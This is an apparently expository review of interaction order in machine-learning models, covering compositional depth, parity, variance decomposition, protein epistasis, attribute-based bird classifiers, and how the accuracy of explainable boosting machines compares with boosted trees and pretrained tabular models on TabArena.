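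Similar cases occur in language. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model first represents Texas and then arrives at Austin. The answer depends jointly on "capital" and "Dallas", through an intermediate step that is not in the phrase.

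Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, suggest why composition might be common. In their toy example, a choice between cat and dog determines an animal's colouring, shape and posture. The next step draws the image, and later steps move it, resize it and add a background. A classifier has to work backwards from the pixels to the animal, and Lin and colleagues prove that it can do this optimally by undoing one step at a time.

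### Why depth helps with such functions

A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, but it may need far more of them than a deep network. Suppose the target has n inputs and m continuous derivatives, and the error must stay below ε. Poggio and colleagues show that a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units. If the target is a tree of equally smooth two-input functions, a deep network with the same tree needs on the order of (n − 1) · ε^(−2/m). With m = 2, ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, the shallow network needs 10,000 units for eight inputs and the deep one needs 70. For sixteen inputs, the shallow network needs 100 million and the deep one needs 150. The deep network needs so few because each part approximates a function of only two inputs, and the smoothness of these functions limits how much errors grow as they pass up the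 tree.

Multiplication shows the same difference between deep and shallow networks. Since (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv, a network that can square numbers can also multiply them. A smooth, curved activation function behaves like a square over a short enough range, and Lin and colleagues use this to multiply two numbers as accurately as desired with four units. A tree of these multipliers handles n numbers with about 4n units. They prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ units, so multiplying 32 numbers takes about 4.3 billion units, compared with about 130 in the tree. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, extend the result to wider classes of polynomials.

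However, a task can require high order without requiring depth, and parity is an example. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) shows that one hidden layer with about 3k/2 ordinary units can compute the parity of k inputs. Parity depends only on how many inputs are yes, so the network can add up the inputs and apply a zigzag curve to the total. This conflicts with a proposition by Poggio and colleagues that deep networks represent parity with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones. They discuss a theorem by Johan Håstad alongside it, but that theorem concerns circuits of AND and OR gates, which cannot count their inputs so easily.

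The argument for depth also assumes that the target is a composition of smooth functions with few inputs each, and that the network's connections include the target's tree. The figure for shallow networks applies to the hardest smooth functions of n inputs. A particular composition may need fewer units, although Poggio and colleagues list some that provably need exponentially many. The theorems show only that a suitable network exists, and Danhofer and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient method can learn every such function from examples.

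Poggio and colleagues tested part of this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks whose units each saw a 3 by 3 patch of the layer below clearly beat fully connected ones, even without the usual weight sharing across positions. This suggests that local composition suits image tasks. The experiment does not show what order of interaction those tasks need, because it did not limit the order in any of the networks.

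If the assumptions hold, they weaken the statistical case for pairs. That case relied on the difficulty of estimating an arbitrary function of ten inputs, where halving the error takes 64 times as much data. Danhofer and colleagues cite work by Bauer and Kohler in which how fast a deep network improves with more data depends on the number of inputs to each function in the composition, not the total number. With two inputs per function and the same limit on steepness, halving the error takes about four times as much data. A high-order function can therefore still be fairly easy to estimate.

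### The same tree can have a high or a low order

Composition makes high order possible, but the actual order depends on what the functions in the tree compute. Take four independent inputs, each yes half the time. One function combines the first two inputs and also the last two, and another combines the two results. The variance then divides as follows:

| Lower functions | Upper function | Main effects | Pairs | Triples | All four |
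|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Add | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AND | OR | 57% | 35% | 6% | 2% |
| AND | AND | 27% | 40% | 27% | 7% |
| XOR | XOR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A pairwise model can capture 92% of the variance when the tree is an OR of ANDs, 67% when every function is AND, and none when every function is XOR.

This limits what follows from a very general theorem by Danhofer and colleagues, which states that any function a computer can evaluate efficiently is a composition of a manageable number of functions with few inputs each. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, explains that this is because each step of a computation depends on only a few symbols, so the whole computation unrolls into a circuit of gates with at most three inputs. The theorem covers almost any task people would give a network, but also plain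 addition, which has order one.

Some functions need interactions to be approximated well, but only among a small share of their inputs at a time. In a function called Tribes, voters are split into groups, and the output is yes if everyone in at least one group votes yes. *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019) shows that the share of variance explained by main effects shrinks roughly as (log n)²/n as the number of voters n grows, so single-input curves become almost useless. But Tribes can be computed by a circuit with only two layers of AND and OR gates. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts a result by Linial, Mansour and Nisan that applies to circuits of this kind with a fixed number of layers. If the circuit is not too large, almost all the variance lies in terms whose order is at most some power of log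 n. For large n this is far below n, though it can be well above two.

Majority vote with an odd number of voters contains a term that involves all of them, yet its main effects keep about 2/π, or 64%, of the variance however many voters there are, as *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem* (2026) notes. Adding pairs does not help, because reversing every vote reverses the result but leaves every pair effect unchanged. A classifier on the log-odds scale needs only main effects, since the sum of the votes is enough to classify every case correctly.

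### The error floor for a product of three inputs

A product of three inputs shows how far a pairwise model can succeed when the real mechanism has order three. Suppose the inputs are independent, each with mean m and variance 1, and write each as xⱼ = m + zⱼ. Then

x₁x₂x₃ = m³ + m²(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + m(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃

The three groups of terms after the constant are the main effects, the pair effects and the triple effect. The z's and the products of different z's all have mean zero and variance 1, and are uncorrelated with one another. The main effects therefore have a total variance of 3m⁴, the pair effects 3m² and the triple effect 1. The best pairwise model keeps everything except the triple effect, so its mean squared error is 1, which more data or tuning cannot reduce.

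This error floor is the same for every m, but its share of the total variance varies with m. The last column of the table gives the average order of the terms, weighted by their shares of the variance. A formula for products in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) gives the same averages.

| Mean m | Main effects | Pair effects | Triple effect | Average order |
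|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 39% | 52% | 2.42 |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 1.71 |
| 2 | 79% | 20% | 1.6% | 1.23 |
| 5 | 96% | 4% | 0.05% | 1.04 |

At m = 2, the variances are 48, 12 and 1 out of 61. The mechanism is the same in every row, and only the inputs' variation relative to their mean changes. A pairwise model explains none of the variance when the inputs are centred on zero, but 98.4% of it when their standard deviation is half their mean. Whether that counts as "nearly pairwise" depends on the standard. *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025) uses a common standard, which defines a function's order as the smallest order at which the terms up to that order account for 99% of the variance. By this standard, the product has order three at m = 2 and order two at m = 5.

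The existence of functions like parity is therefore weak evidence about real tasks. Even a task that multiplies three inputs can look almost pairwise in the data, particularly if the inputs are quantities such as lengths or prices that stay well above zero. But this depends on having few factors. With twenty factors and m = 2, main effects and pairs account for only 20% of the variance.

### Evidence from digits and sentences

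Hoyt and Owen also measured the average order of a trained network that classified handwritten digits from 784 pixels with 98.5% accuracy. They drew each pixel's value independently from the values it takes across the data set, then varied one pixel at a time and recorded how much the output changed. The network's ten scores, one per digit, had average orders between 1.70 and 1.90. After the final softmax step, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities, the average orders were between 3.4 and 8.8.

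On the scale of the scores, a network with no limit on interaction order relied mostly on small groups of pixels. However, images with independently sampled pixels look like speckled noise instead of pen strokes, and the network may combine pixels differently on real digits. Hoyt and Owen acknowledge that real images occupy only a very small part of the space they sampled.

Physics gives another reason to expect low order. Lin and colleagues note that the energy functions that determine the probability of a physical state are usually polynomials of degree two to four. If the log-probability of the data is a polynomial of degree two in each of two classes, Bayes' theorem implies that the log-odds between the classes have degree at most two. But they warn that this simplicity generally disappears when some variables are hidden or when we observe only complicated functions of them, as is usual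 with a photograph. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that the functions worth studying are those that recognise dogs from pixels, whatever their polynomial order.

Defenders of high-order terms can also accept that these terms account for little of the variance, but argue that they decide the hard cases, which an average over all cases hides. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, 2021) provides some support for this. It defines the sensitivity of a text as the number of separate groups of words that could each be changed to alter the answer. Sensitivity is related to order. *A regularity lemma, and low-weight approximators, for low-degree polynomial threshold functions* (2009) states that, for a yes-or-no function of independent inputs, with inputs and answers evenly split, the average number of inputs that would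 each flip the answer alone equals the function's average order. This holds only approximately for Hahn's measure, which changes groups of words in realistic text, and it concerns the answer rather than the log-odds.

Hahn compared 15 language tasks and found higher sensitivity on the challenging tasks in GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, than on simple text classification. Sensitivity also predicted how well simple word-based classifiers performed and which texts within a task were hard for them. Hahn suggests that large pretrained language models succeed partly because they convert text into representations from which a low-sensitivity function can compute the answer.

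## The view that order depends on how the inputs are described

Hahn suggests that a pretrained language model converts a text into representations from which a simple function can compute the answer. If so, the same task has a high interaction order in the words and a low one in the representations. On the third view, every task's interaction order depends on the choice of inputs and output scale, so an accuracy gap depends on that choice as well as on the task.

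Applying an invertible transformation to each input separately leaves the order and the variance shares unchanged. For example, replacing floor area with its logarithm changes neither, because any function of area, alone or with age, can be rewritten as a function of log area. The order can change when the new inputs combine the old ones, or when the output is expressed on a different scale.

### Logarithms, running products and rotations

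A product of positive factors becomes additive under a logarithmic link because the link transforms the output. A model that takes the logs of a box's length, width and height but still predicts the volume itself has order three, the same as a model that uses the original measurements.

Taking logs can raise the order of a function. A repair bill that adds parts and labour has order one in dollars. But an extra $10 of labour raises the log of a $10 bill by 0.69 and the log of a $100 bill by only 0.095, so parts and labour interact on the log scale. A quantity such as xy + z has order two in its original units and order three after taking logs.

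Logs also require positive numbers. If the factors of a product can be negative, the log of the product's absolute value is still a sum, but the product's sign is a parity function, which depends on whether the number of negative factors is odd or even.

Parity becomes order one if someone supplies the product of the inputs as an extra column, but it can also become order one without an extra column. With each yes written as −1 and each no as +1, as before, we can replace the inputs x₁, …, x_k with their running products: z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₁x₂, and so on up to z_k = x₁x₂…x_k. The inputs −1, +1, −1, −1 become −1, −1, +1, −1. This loses no information, because each old input after the first is the product of two neighbouring new ones, xⱼ = zⱼ₋₁zⱼ. If the old inputs are independent and evenly split, so are the new ones. But the parity of all k old inputs is now z_k, so its order has fallen from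 k to one.

The recoding also raises the order of x_k from one to two. With k inputs there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible parities of one or more of them, and a recoding of this kind only changes which k of those parities have order one. A description that simplifies one task complicates others, so choosing a description requires knowing which task matters. If the answer is the parity of an unknown ten out of 100 inputs, there are about 17 trillion parities to choose from, and finding the right one amounts to solving the problem.

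The third case is a rotation. Let u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₂ − x₁)/√2, which are the original axes turned by 45 degrees. The product x₁x₂ equals (u² − v²)/2, so an interaction between the old inputs is a sum of two curves in the new ones. Conversely, the curve u² equals x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, which contains an interaction. California's coast runs roughly from north-west to south-east, so a house price that depends on distance from the sea is close to a curve in one rotated coordinate, but describing it with latitude and longitude requires an interaction between them.

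Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, built a model called SPAM on this fact. They write the pairwise part of a polynomial as

Σ λᵢ (uᵢ · x)²

where each uᵢ is a direction, meaning a list of weights for the inputs, and λᵢ is a number. With d inputs, d directions at right angles are always enough, so every quadratic function is additive along suitably rotated axes. SPAM has order two in the original inputs and order one along its own directions. When there are very many inputs, it can use far fewer than d directions, which keeps the model manageable. On a collection of newsgroup articles with 146,016 word features, there are about 10.7 billion possible pairs, but each direction needs only 146,016 weights.

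Rotation alone does not work for higher orders. The product of three inputs is a sum of cubes,

24xyz = (x + y + z)³ + (x − y − z)³ + (−x + y − z)³ + (−x − y + z)³

but it takes four directions, and three-dimensional space has room for only three axes. The product is still additive if a model can treat the four sums as separate inputs.

### When low order is an empty claim

A network with one hidden layer is additive in weighted sums of its inputs, because each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum and the output adds up the results. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function, so nearly any task has order one when its inputs are described by suitable weighted sums.

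Deep classifiers reach the same result at their last layer. Most of them compute a list of final features h₁(x), …, h_m(x) and then give each class c the score

s_c = b_c + Σ w_cj hⱼ(x)

with learned numbers b and w. The log-odds between two classes is the difference between their scores, which is again a weighted sum of the features. The classifier is therefore additive in its final features, on the same log-odds scale that capped classifiers use. This is true of an accurate network, an untrained one and one that computes parity. The accuracy gap is exactly zero, because the restriction removes nothing.

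Calling a model low-order therefore means nothing unless something constrains its features. A modeller can constrain them by fixing them before training, by computing each one from a few inputs (as a NAM does), or by requiring each one to match a human-provided label.

The output scale needs a constraint too. If k yes-or-no inputs have the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination has a different total. A curve that can take any shape could then map each total to any output, so every function of these inputs would count as additive. A curve that never falls can turn A + B into "both A and B" by jumping between 1 and 2, but it cannot produce XOR. In an additive model, the scores of the two mixed cases (only A, only B) add up to the same number as the scores of the two matching cases (neither, both). XOR would need both mixed cases to score higher than both matching ones, which is impossible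 if the sums are equal.

Findings about inputs are therefore hard to carry over to a network's internal features. If an EBM is as accurate as an unrestricted network on a table with 30 columns, that is evidence about interactions among the columns, but not about how many hidden units act jointly, since each hidden unit already mixes columns. A simple last layer also does not show that the network has low order in its inputs, because a sum of order-ten features can itself have order ten.

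Even within one layer, the order depends on the choice of axes. Rotating a layer's features and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can turn a nonlinear function of one feature into an interaction between several. Checking a network term by term requires showing both that each term involves only a few features and that each feature is simple enough to check.

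### Protein measurements with and without an output scale

Genetics is a good test of this view because researchers have analysed the same measurements on different output scales. They make combinations of mutations and measure a property of each variant, such as how tightly an antibody binds to a virus. They call an interaction between mutations epistasis, and high-order epistasis if it involves three or more.

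Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, showed how the wrong scale creates false interactions. They simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the total through a gently saturating curve. A standard decomposition of the results produced interactions of up to fourth order, although the simulation contained none.

To correct for this, they estimate the average effect of each mutation, add these effects to predict every variant, and fit a smooth curve that relates the predictions to the measurements. They then use the curve to convert the measurements to an additive scale and decompose them again. In a simulation with both real interactions and a saturating scale, the corrected terms matched the true ones much better (R² = 0.93) than the uncorrected terms did (R² = 0.24).

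Sailer and Harms applied the method to seven real data sets in which others had reported high-order epistasis, and found a nonlinear scale in five of them. In data on an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics, two large pair effects almost vanished after the correction, and six of 27 interaction terms changed sign. But on the corrected scale, terms of order three and above still accounted for 12.7% of the variation on average, ranging from 2.2% to 31.0%.

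That average probably overstates what is typical. Sailer and Harms note that researchers had published these data sets because they were interesting. Most contain only 32 or 64 variants, and the variation figures measure how well the models fit those variants, not how well they predict new ones. Most also concern mutations or gene variants scattered across a genome rather than changes within one protein.

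Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, analysed 20 protein data sets with between 32 and 160,000 possible variants. They add up main effects and interactions to get a score s, then convert it into a predicted measurement y with an S-shaped curve:

y = L + (U − L) / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

L and U are the lowest and highest values that the experiment can measure, and the method estimates both along with the effects. The table gives the median share of variance that models explained in variants they were not trained on.

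| Highest order in the model | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The share that main effects and pairs leave unexplained falls from 13% to 4%, and some of that 4% is measurement noise. One curve with two adjustable numbers improved the additive model more than all the pair effects did. Pairs still matter for some proteins. In a fluorescent jellyfish protein, they account for 38% of the variance even with the curve.

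Most of the apparent interaction seems to come from limits on what the experiments can measure. In a data set of 65,536 antibody variants, 99.9% have the lowest value, so most mutations seem to do nothing unless several others are also present. The curve raised the additive model's share of explained variance from 1% to 97%. In another antibody data set of the same size, nearly all variants fall within the measurable range, and the curve made little difference.

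*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) objects that an output curve can also hide real interactions. Dupic and colleagues simulated twelve mutations with additive effects, four pairwise interactions and no output curve. When they plotted the simulated values against an additive model's predictions, the points still bent, as if the measurements were saturating. They also argue that the right scale is sometimes known in advance. Many of the 20 data sets report the free energy of binding, and physical chemistry gives reason to expect free energies to add, so applying a curve to that scale may misrepresent the biology. In their own antibody data, many of the variants at the extremes shared particular mutations, which suggests specific effects rather than a limit of the instrument.

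Park and colleagues reply in *Response to “Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple”* that a limited measuring range affects data on free energy too. To test whether the curve absorbs real interactions, they also simulated data that contained only third-order effects and the curve. Models with main effects and pairs explained none of the variance, as they should. This test does not fully answer the objection, since a rising curve can absorb an interaction like AND, which has main effects, more easily than a pure one. But where nearly every variant sits at the bottom of the scale, a measurement limit is the more plausible explanation.

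The order of an effect also depends on the reference point. Geneticists often measure each mutation's effect on one natural protein instead of averaging over all variants. If a protein works only when mutations A and B are both present, neither mutation alone affects the original protein, and the whole result looks like an interaction. If effects are instead averaged over all four variants, main effects account for two thirds of the variance, as in the earlier AND example. When Park and colleagues calculated effects from one reference protein, models up to third order explained a median of less than 20% of the variance among variants with more mutations.

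High-order terms can matter for some purposes even when they explain only a small share of the variance. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories*, removed these terms from data sets with five mutations and found that this greatly changed which evolutionary paths were accessible. Park and colleagues' result is also limited in scope, because each of their data sets varies at most 16 positions and holds the rest of the protein fixed. They acknowledge that high-order interactions might appear in experiments that change how the whole protein folds.

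### Bird photographs described by named attributes

Image classifiers provide a case where the inputs change instead of the output scale. In 2022, one group of researchers at Meta published two models, SPAM and the neural basis model (NBM), that classify birds from lists of attributes such as orange legs, striped wings or a needle-shaped beak. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) introduced the NBM, a GAM that builds every input's curve from about 100 shared basic curves, which a single small network learns. A pairwise version builds each pair's surface from shared basic surfaces.

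Radenovic and colleagues obtain the attributes by passing each photograph through ResNet-50, an image network with no cap on interaction order, and taking its 2,048 features at each point of a 14 by 14 grid. A linear classifier for each attribute turns these features into a score at each point, and the highest score on the grid becomes the attribute's value. The resulting table has 278 columns.

The next table compares models that received these attributes. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and iNaturalist has 1,486 bird classes. The last column gives mean average precision on a household-object detection task with 2,618 attributes. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

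| Model | Highest order | CUB | iNaturalist | Household objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 74.5 | 39.3 | 19.2 |
| NBM | 1 | 76.8 | 42.3 | 21.7 |
| NBM with pairs | 2 | 77.7 | 46.8 | 23.8 |
| SPAM, linear, pairs | 2 | 77.9 | 46.1 | 23.6 |
| SPAM, linear, triples | 3 | 77.4 | 46.8 | 23.7 |
| Ordinary neural network | no limit | 76.8 | 45.8 | 23.8 |

Pairs matched or beat the unrestricted network on all three tasks, and curves alone did so on CUB. Adding triples to SPAM slightly raised accuracy on iNaturalist and slightly lowered it on CUB. With attributes as inputs, recognising a bird needed no more than pairs here, although it is a standard example of a task that needs many pixels jointly.

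However, the result covers only the last step. ResNet-50 had already combined large numbers of pixels to detect attributes such as a striped wing, so the system as a whole is not low-order in pixels. All the models received the same attributes, so the comparison does not measure any accuracy lost in reducing a photograph to 278 numbers. Still, the result is not true by construction, as it would be for a classifier's own final features, because these attributes correspond to labels that people chose in advance.

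The same two papers also report results on ordinary tables, where the gap was largest. In predicting the type of forest on a plot of land from 54 columns of map data, the pairwise NBM was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 96.3% for a version with triples and 96.9% for the unrestricted network. So the map data needed triples, whereas pairs were enough for the photographs once they had been turned into attributes.

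The forest results also show that order is not the only limit on accuracy. SPAM with triples at first reached 88.6%, slightly less than the NBM with pairs. When Dubey and colleagues gave each input eight learned curves instead of one, accuracy rose to 94.1% with the same cap on order.

### Whether some descriptions are privileged

Defenders of the other two views can reply that some descriptions are better than others. People understand what the columns of a table mean. A doctor can judge whether a curve for age or blood pressure is plausible, but nobody has expectations about 0.7 times age minus 0.7 times blood pressure, even if using that combination makes the model simpler. If a low-order model is meant to let people check it, its order should be measured in inputs they understand.

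Dubey and colleagues found some evidence that people can use pair terms when the inputs have names. They showed participants the seven most important terms behind a bird classification, without the photograph, and asked which of two species the model had chosen. Participants were right 71% of the time with SPAM's terms, about three of which were pairs, 67% with a linear model's terms, and 65% with LIME, which explains an unrestricted model after the fact.

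There is a different reason to prefer pixels or tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads). They are what the model receives, so counting order in them covers the entire computation and leaves no earlier network unexamined. But a term for three pixels means little to a reader. Image models that limit interactions between raw patches, covered in a later section, are a compromise, since a reader can at least look at a patch.

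For tables, the two reasons usually favour the same description, because the model receives the columns that people understand. For images they conflict, because attributes have meanings but come from another network. Tables may look low-order partly because people have already put the important combinations into columns. For example, a lender's table may contain the ratio of debt to income, which turns an interaction between two amounts into a single input.

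### Where the three views disagree

Four disagreements between the views can be tested against evidence:

- How large the accuracy gap is. People who think pairs are mostly enough expect a small gap on most tables, even against well-tuned unrestricted models. People who think hard tasks need many inputs jointly expect a large one wherever a task is difficult. On the third view, no single figure is possible without a stated set of inputs and an output scale.
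- What causes the gap. It may come from the missing interactions themselves, or from poorly fitted curves, too little capacity or an unsuitable output scale, as in the forest and protein examples.
- How the gap varies between domains. If difficulty drives it, images and text should show much larger gaps than tables. If the description drives it, the gap on one set of images should shrink when attributes replace pixels, and some tables should show large gaps.
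- Whether learnability explains the results. A small gap may mean that a task contains few high-order interactions, or that the unrestricted model could not learn them from the available data either. Parity is the extreme case, since a network can represent it easily and still fail to learn it.

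## How much accuracy the pairwise limit costs on tables

A carefully tuned EBM usually predicts slightly worse than carefully tuned boosted trees. On the TabArena benchmark, the EBM's error is roughly 3% higher on classification tasks and 6% higher on regression tasks. Newer models pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables beat both by wider margins. Yet several studies find little or no gap between EBMs and boosted trees, mostly because of the data they use and how they tune the models.

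### How TabArena compares models

Erickson and colleagues started with 1,053 data sets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51 (38 classification tasks and 13 regression tasks). They removed duplicates, data generated by a formula, and tables extracted from images or similar sources. They also required 500 to 250,000 training cases and a task suited to a random split into training and test cases, which rules out forecasting. Only 39 of the 300 data sets in a benchmark by Ye and colleagues met these criteria.

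The leaderboard gives up to three results for each model: default, tuned, and tuned and ensembled. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain its results.

TabArena measures error with AUC for yes-or-no tasks, log-loss for tasks with more than two classes and RMSE for numerical targets. These measures can't be averaged directly, so the main ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model gains points by beating other models on a data set. If two models' ratings differ by D points, the higher-rated one should win on a share of data sets equal to

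1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model is expected to win 50% of the time against a model with the same rating and 91% of the time against one rated 400 points lower. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

Elo counts a narrow win as much as a large one, so a model can have a high expected win rate while predicting only slightly better than the others. The leaderboard therefore also reports "improvability", the average percentage gap between a model's error and the best model's error on each data set, where lower is better.

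### The gap between the EBM and boosted trees

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the standings of 99 entries as of October 2026. The next table shows some of them. LightGBM is a library for boosted trees, and RealMLP is an ordinary neural network with carefully chosen settings. The last two rows are pretrained models with default settings, and the other models are tuned and ensembled.

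| Model | Elo, all 51 | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability, classification | Improvability, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 32.1% | 38.7% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,410 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| RealMLP | 1,476 | 1,464 | 1,670 | 17.7% | 7.4% |
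| LimiX-2 | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 5.7% | 0.7% |

LightGBM's rating is 114 points higher than the EBM's on classification and 365 points higher on regression. With those gaps, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 66% of classification data sets and 89% of regression data sets. The ratings are based on results against all the other entries, so the actual head-to-head record may differ somewhat.

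The differences in error are smaller than a win rate of 89% might suggest. The improvability figures imply that the EBM's error is about 2% to 4% higher than LightGBM's on classification and 5% to 7% higher on regression, depending on which model's error is the base for the percentage. For many purposes, an error 6% higher would be acceptable in exchange for a model that people can inspect.

The comparison with linear models also suggests that pairs are mostly enough. Measured by improvability, the EBM, which uses only single-feature curves and selected pairs, closes 79% of the gap between linear models and LightGBM on both classification and regression.

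The regression result is less certain because it comes from only 13 data sets. The lower error bar for the EBM's regression rating extends 190 points down, compared with 64 points for LightGBM's. An EBM also includes only some of the possible pairs, so it can lose accuracy from missing pairs as well as from missing higher-order terms.

A model can also fall this far behind without a cap on interaction order. Random forests can use interactions of any order, yet on regression they are 332 points behind LightGBM and level with the EBM to within the error bars. How a model learns its terms can matter as much as which terms it may contain. TabArena measures how much performance someone gives up by choosing an EBM, but only experiments that vary the cap alone can show how much of that loss comes from the cap.

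### Tuning widens the gap

At default settings, the overall gap disappears:

| | EBM, default | LightGBM, default | EBM, tuned and ensembled | LightGBM, tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, all 51 | 1,192 | 1,184 | 1,254 | 1,410 |
| Elo, classification | 1,245 | 1,185 | 1,302 | 1,416 |
| Elo, regression | 1,043 | 1,233 | 1,150 | 1,515 |

Tuning and ensembling add about 60 points to the EBM's overall rating and more than 220 to LightGBM's. The EBM probably gains less because it already averages many resampled models by default and has fewer ways to overfit.

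A study that runs every model with default settings will therefore tend to find that EBMs match boosted trees on classification, as Nori and colleagues did in 2019. That result is useful for someone who won't tune a model, but it is weaker evidence about how much joint dependence the data contain, because the unrestricted model has not reached its best accuracy. On regression, however, EBMs are less accurate than boosted trees even with default settings.

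### Pretrained models lead by much more

The measured accuracy gap depends even more on the comparison model than on tuning. In 2013, Lou and colleagues compared their pairwise model with a random forest and found similar errors. The EBM now has a higher overall rating than a tuned random forest, but it is 156 points behind LightGBM and about 700 behind Kumo-Tabular, which implies that Kumo-Tabular would beat it on about 98% of data sets.

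Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2 are pretrained tabular models, which are typically neural networks trained on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. For a new task, the network reads the labelled training cases together with the unlabelled cases and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. It has in effect already learned what kinds of relationship tables tend to contain.

The EBM achieves a smaller share of the improvement over linear models when it is compared with these models. Measured by improvability over all 51 data sets, it closes 79% of the gap between linear models and LightGBM, but only 45% of the gap between linear models and Kumo-Tabular. Comparisons with older baselines therefore understated how much accuracy people give up by choosing an EBM.

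They did not necessarily understate the cost of the pairwise limit. LightGBM has no such limit, but its error is still 12% to 15% above Kumo-Tabular's, compared with 16% to 20% for the EBM. Boosted trees therefore share most of the EBM's shortfall.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows how much pretraining alone can contribute. They kept the architecture of an existing pretrained model, TabICLv2, and improved only the artificial tables used to train it. The new tables had more varied functions, and their numerical targets were no longer distorted after being generated. The model's regression rating rose by 228 points, from 1,688 to 1,916, without any change in how many inputs the network could combine. That gain is more than half of LightGBM's regression lead over the EBM.

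Still, the pretrained models show that boosted trees had not extracted all the predictive information in the tables. What the trees missed may include high-order interactions that pretraining makes easier to learn from limited data, as well as more accurate single-feature curves and pairwise interactions. The leaderboard can't show how much each contributes.

### A panel where the EBM comes out ahead

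The best recent evidence for no gap comes from *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026), which introduces a compact classifier and compares it with the EBM, LightGBM and others on 40 yes-or-no tasks. The EBM had a mean AUC of 0.919 and LightGBM 0.917. The EBM won on 20 data sets, LightGBM on 19, and they tied on one.

Sixteen of the 40 data sets are artificial, and many of these contain pairwise structure that an EBM can represent exactly. The results differ when split by data set type and size. The last two rows are averages of the AUCs that Krishnamoorthy reports for individual data sets.

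| Data sets | Number | EBM, mean AUC | LightGBM, mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 0.919 | 0.917 |
| Artificial | 16 | 0.935 | 0.930 |
| Real | 24 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Real, more than 3,000 cases | 16 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Real, 1,000 cases or fewer | 8 | 0.907 | 0.893 |

The EBM's overall lead comes entirely from one artificial data set, which has 100 inputs and two pairwise interactions hidden among the 4,950 possible pairs. The EBM reached an AUC of 0.956 on it, and LightGBM reached 0.870. Without this data set, LightGBM would be slightly ahead on average. The result does show a strength of the EBM, which searches directly for pairs and can find some that ordinary tree-growing misses. But it doesn't show how often real tables resemble this data set.

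The EBM's lead on the eight small data sets fits the statistical argument for low-order models. More than half of that lead comes from a hepatitis data set with 155 patients. TabArena would exclude it, along with the heart disease and ionosphere data, because all three have fewer than 500 cases.

On the 16 larger real data sets, LightGBM beats the EBM on ten, loses on three, and ties to three decimal places on the other three. This is close to the record that TabArena's classification ratings predict. Measured as one minus the AUC, the EBM's average error on these data sets is about 11% higher than LightGBM's. That gap is larger than TabArena's average, although the study's headline figures show no gap.

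About three quarters of that gap comes from three data sets: wine quality, phoneme (a speech-sound task) and MAGIC gamma (recognising gamma rays from telescope data). On wine quality, the EBM's AUC is 0.857 and LightGBM's is 0.910. The two models' AUCs are within 0.004 of each other on ten of the 16 data sets. The average loss in accuracy from the pairwise limit may therefore be a poor guide to the loss on a particular data set.

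AUC can also make a gap look smaller than it is when both models do well. On the California housing data, which the study converts into a yes-or-no task, the EBM's AUC is 0.957 and the other model's is 0.969. The difference is only 0.012, but one minus the AUC is 39% higher for the EBM.

The tuning was light for every model. LightGBM had eight configurations, with at most 200 trees, and the EBM had four. The EBM also had a fixed limit of five interactions and at most 200 rounds of boosting, whereas Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds for the best accuracy. Both models might have done better with more tuning and higher limits, so it is unclear how these restrictions affected the gap between them. XGBoost, the other boosted-tree model in the study, could grow trees only three or four levels deep, so it does not count as an unrestricted model.

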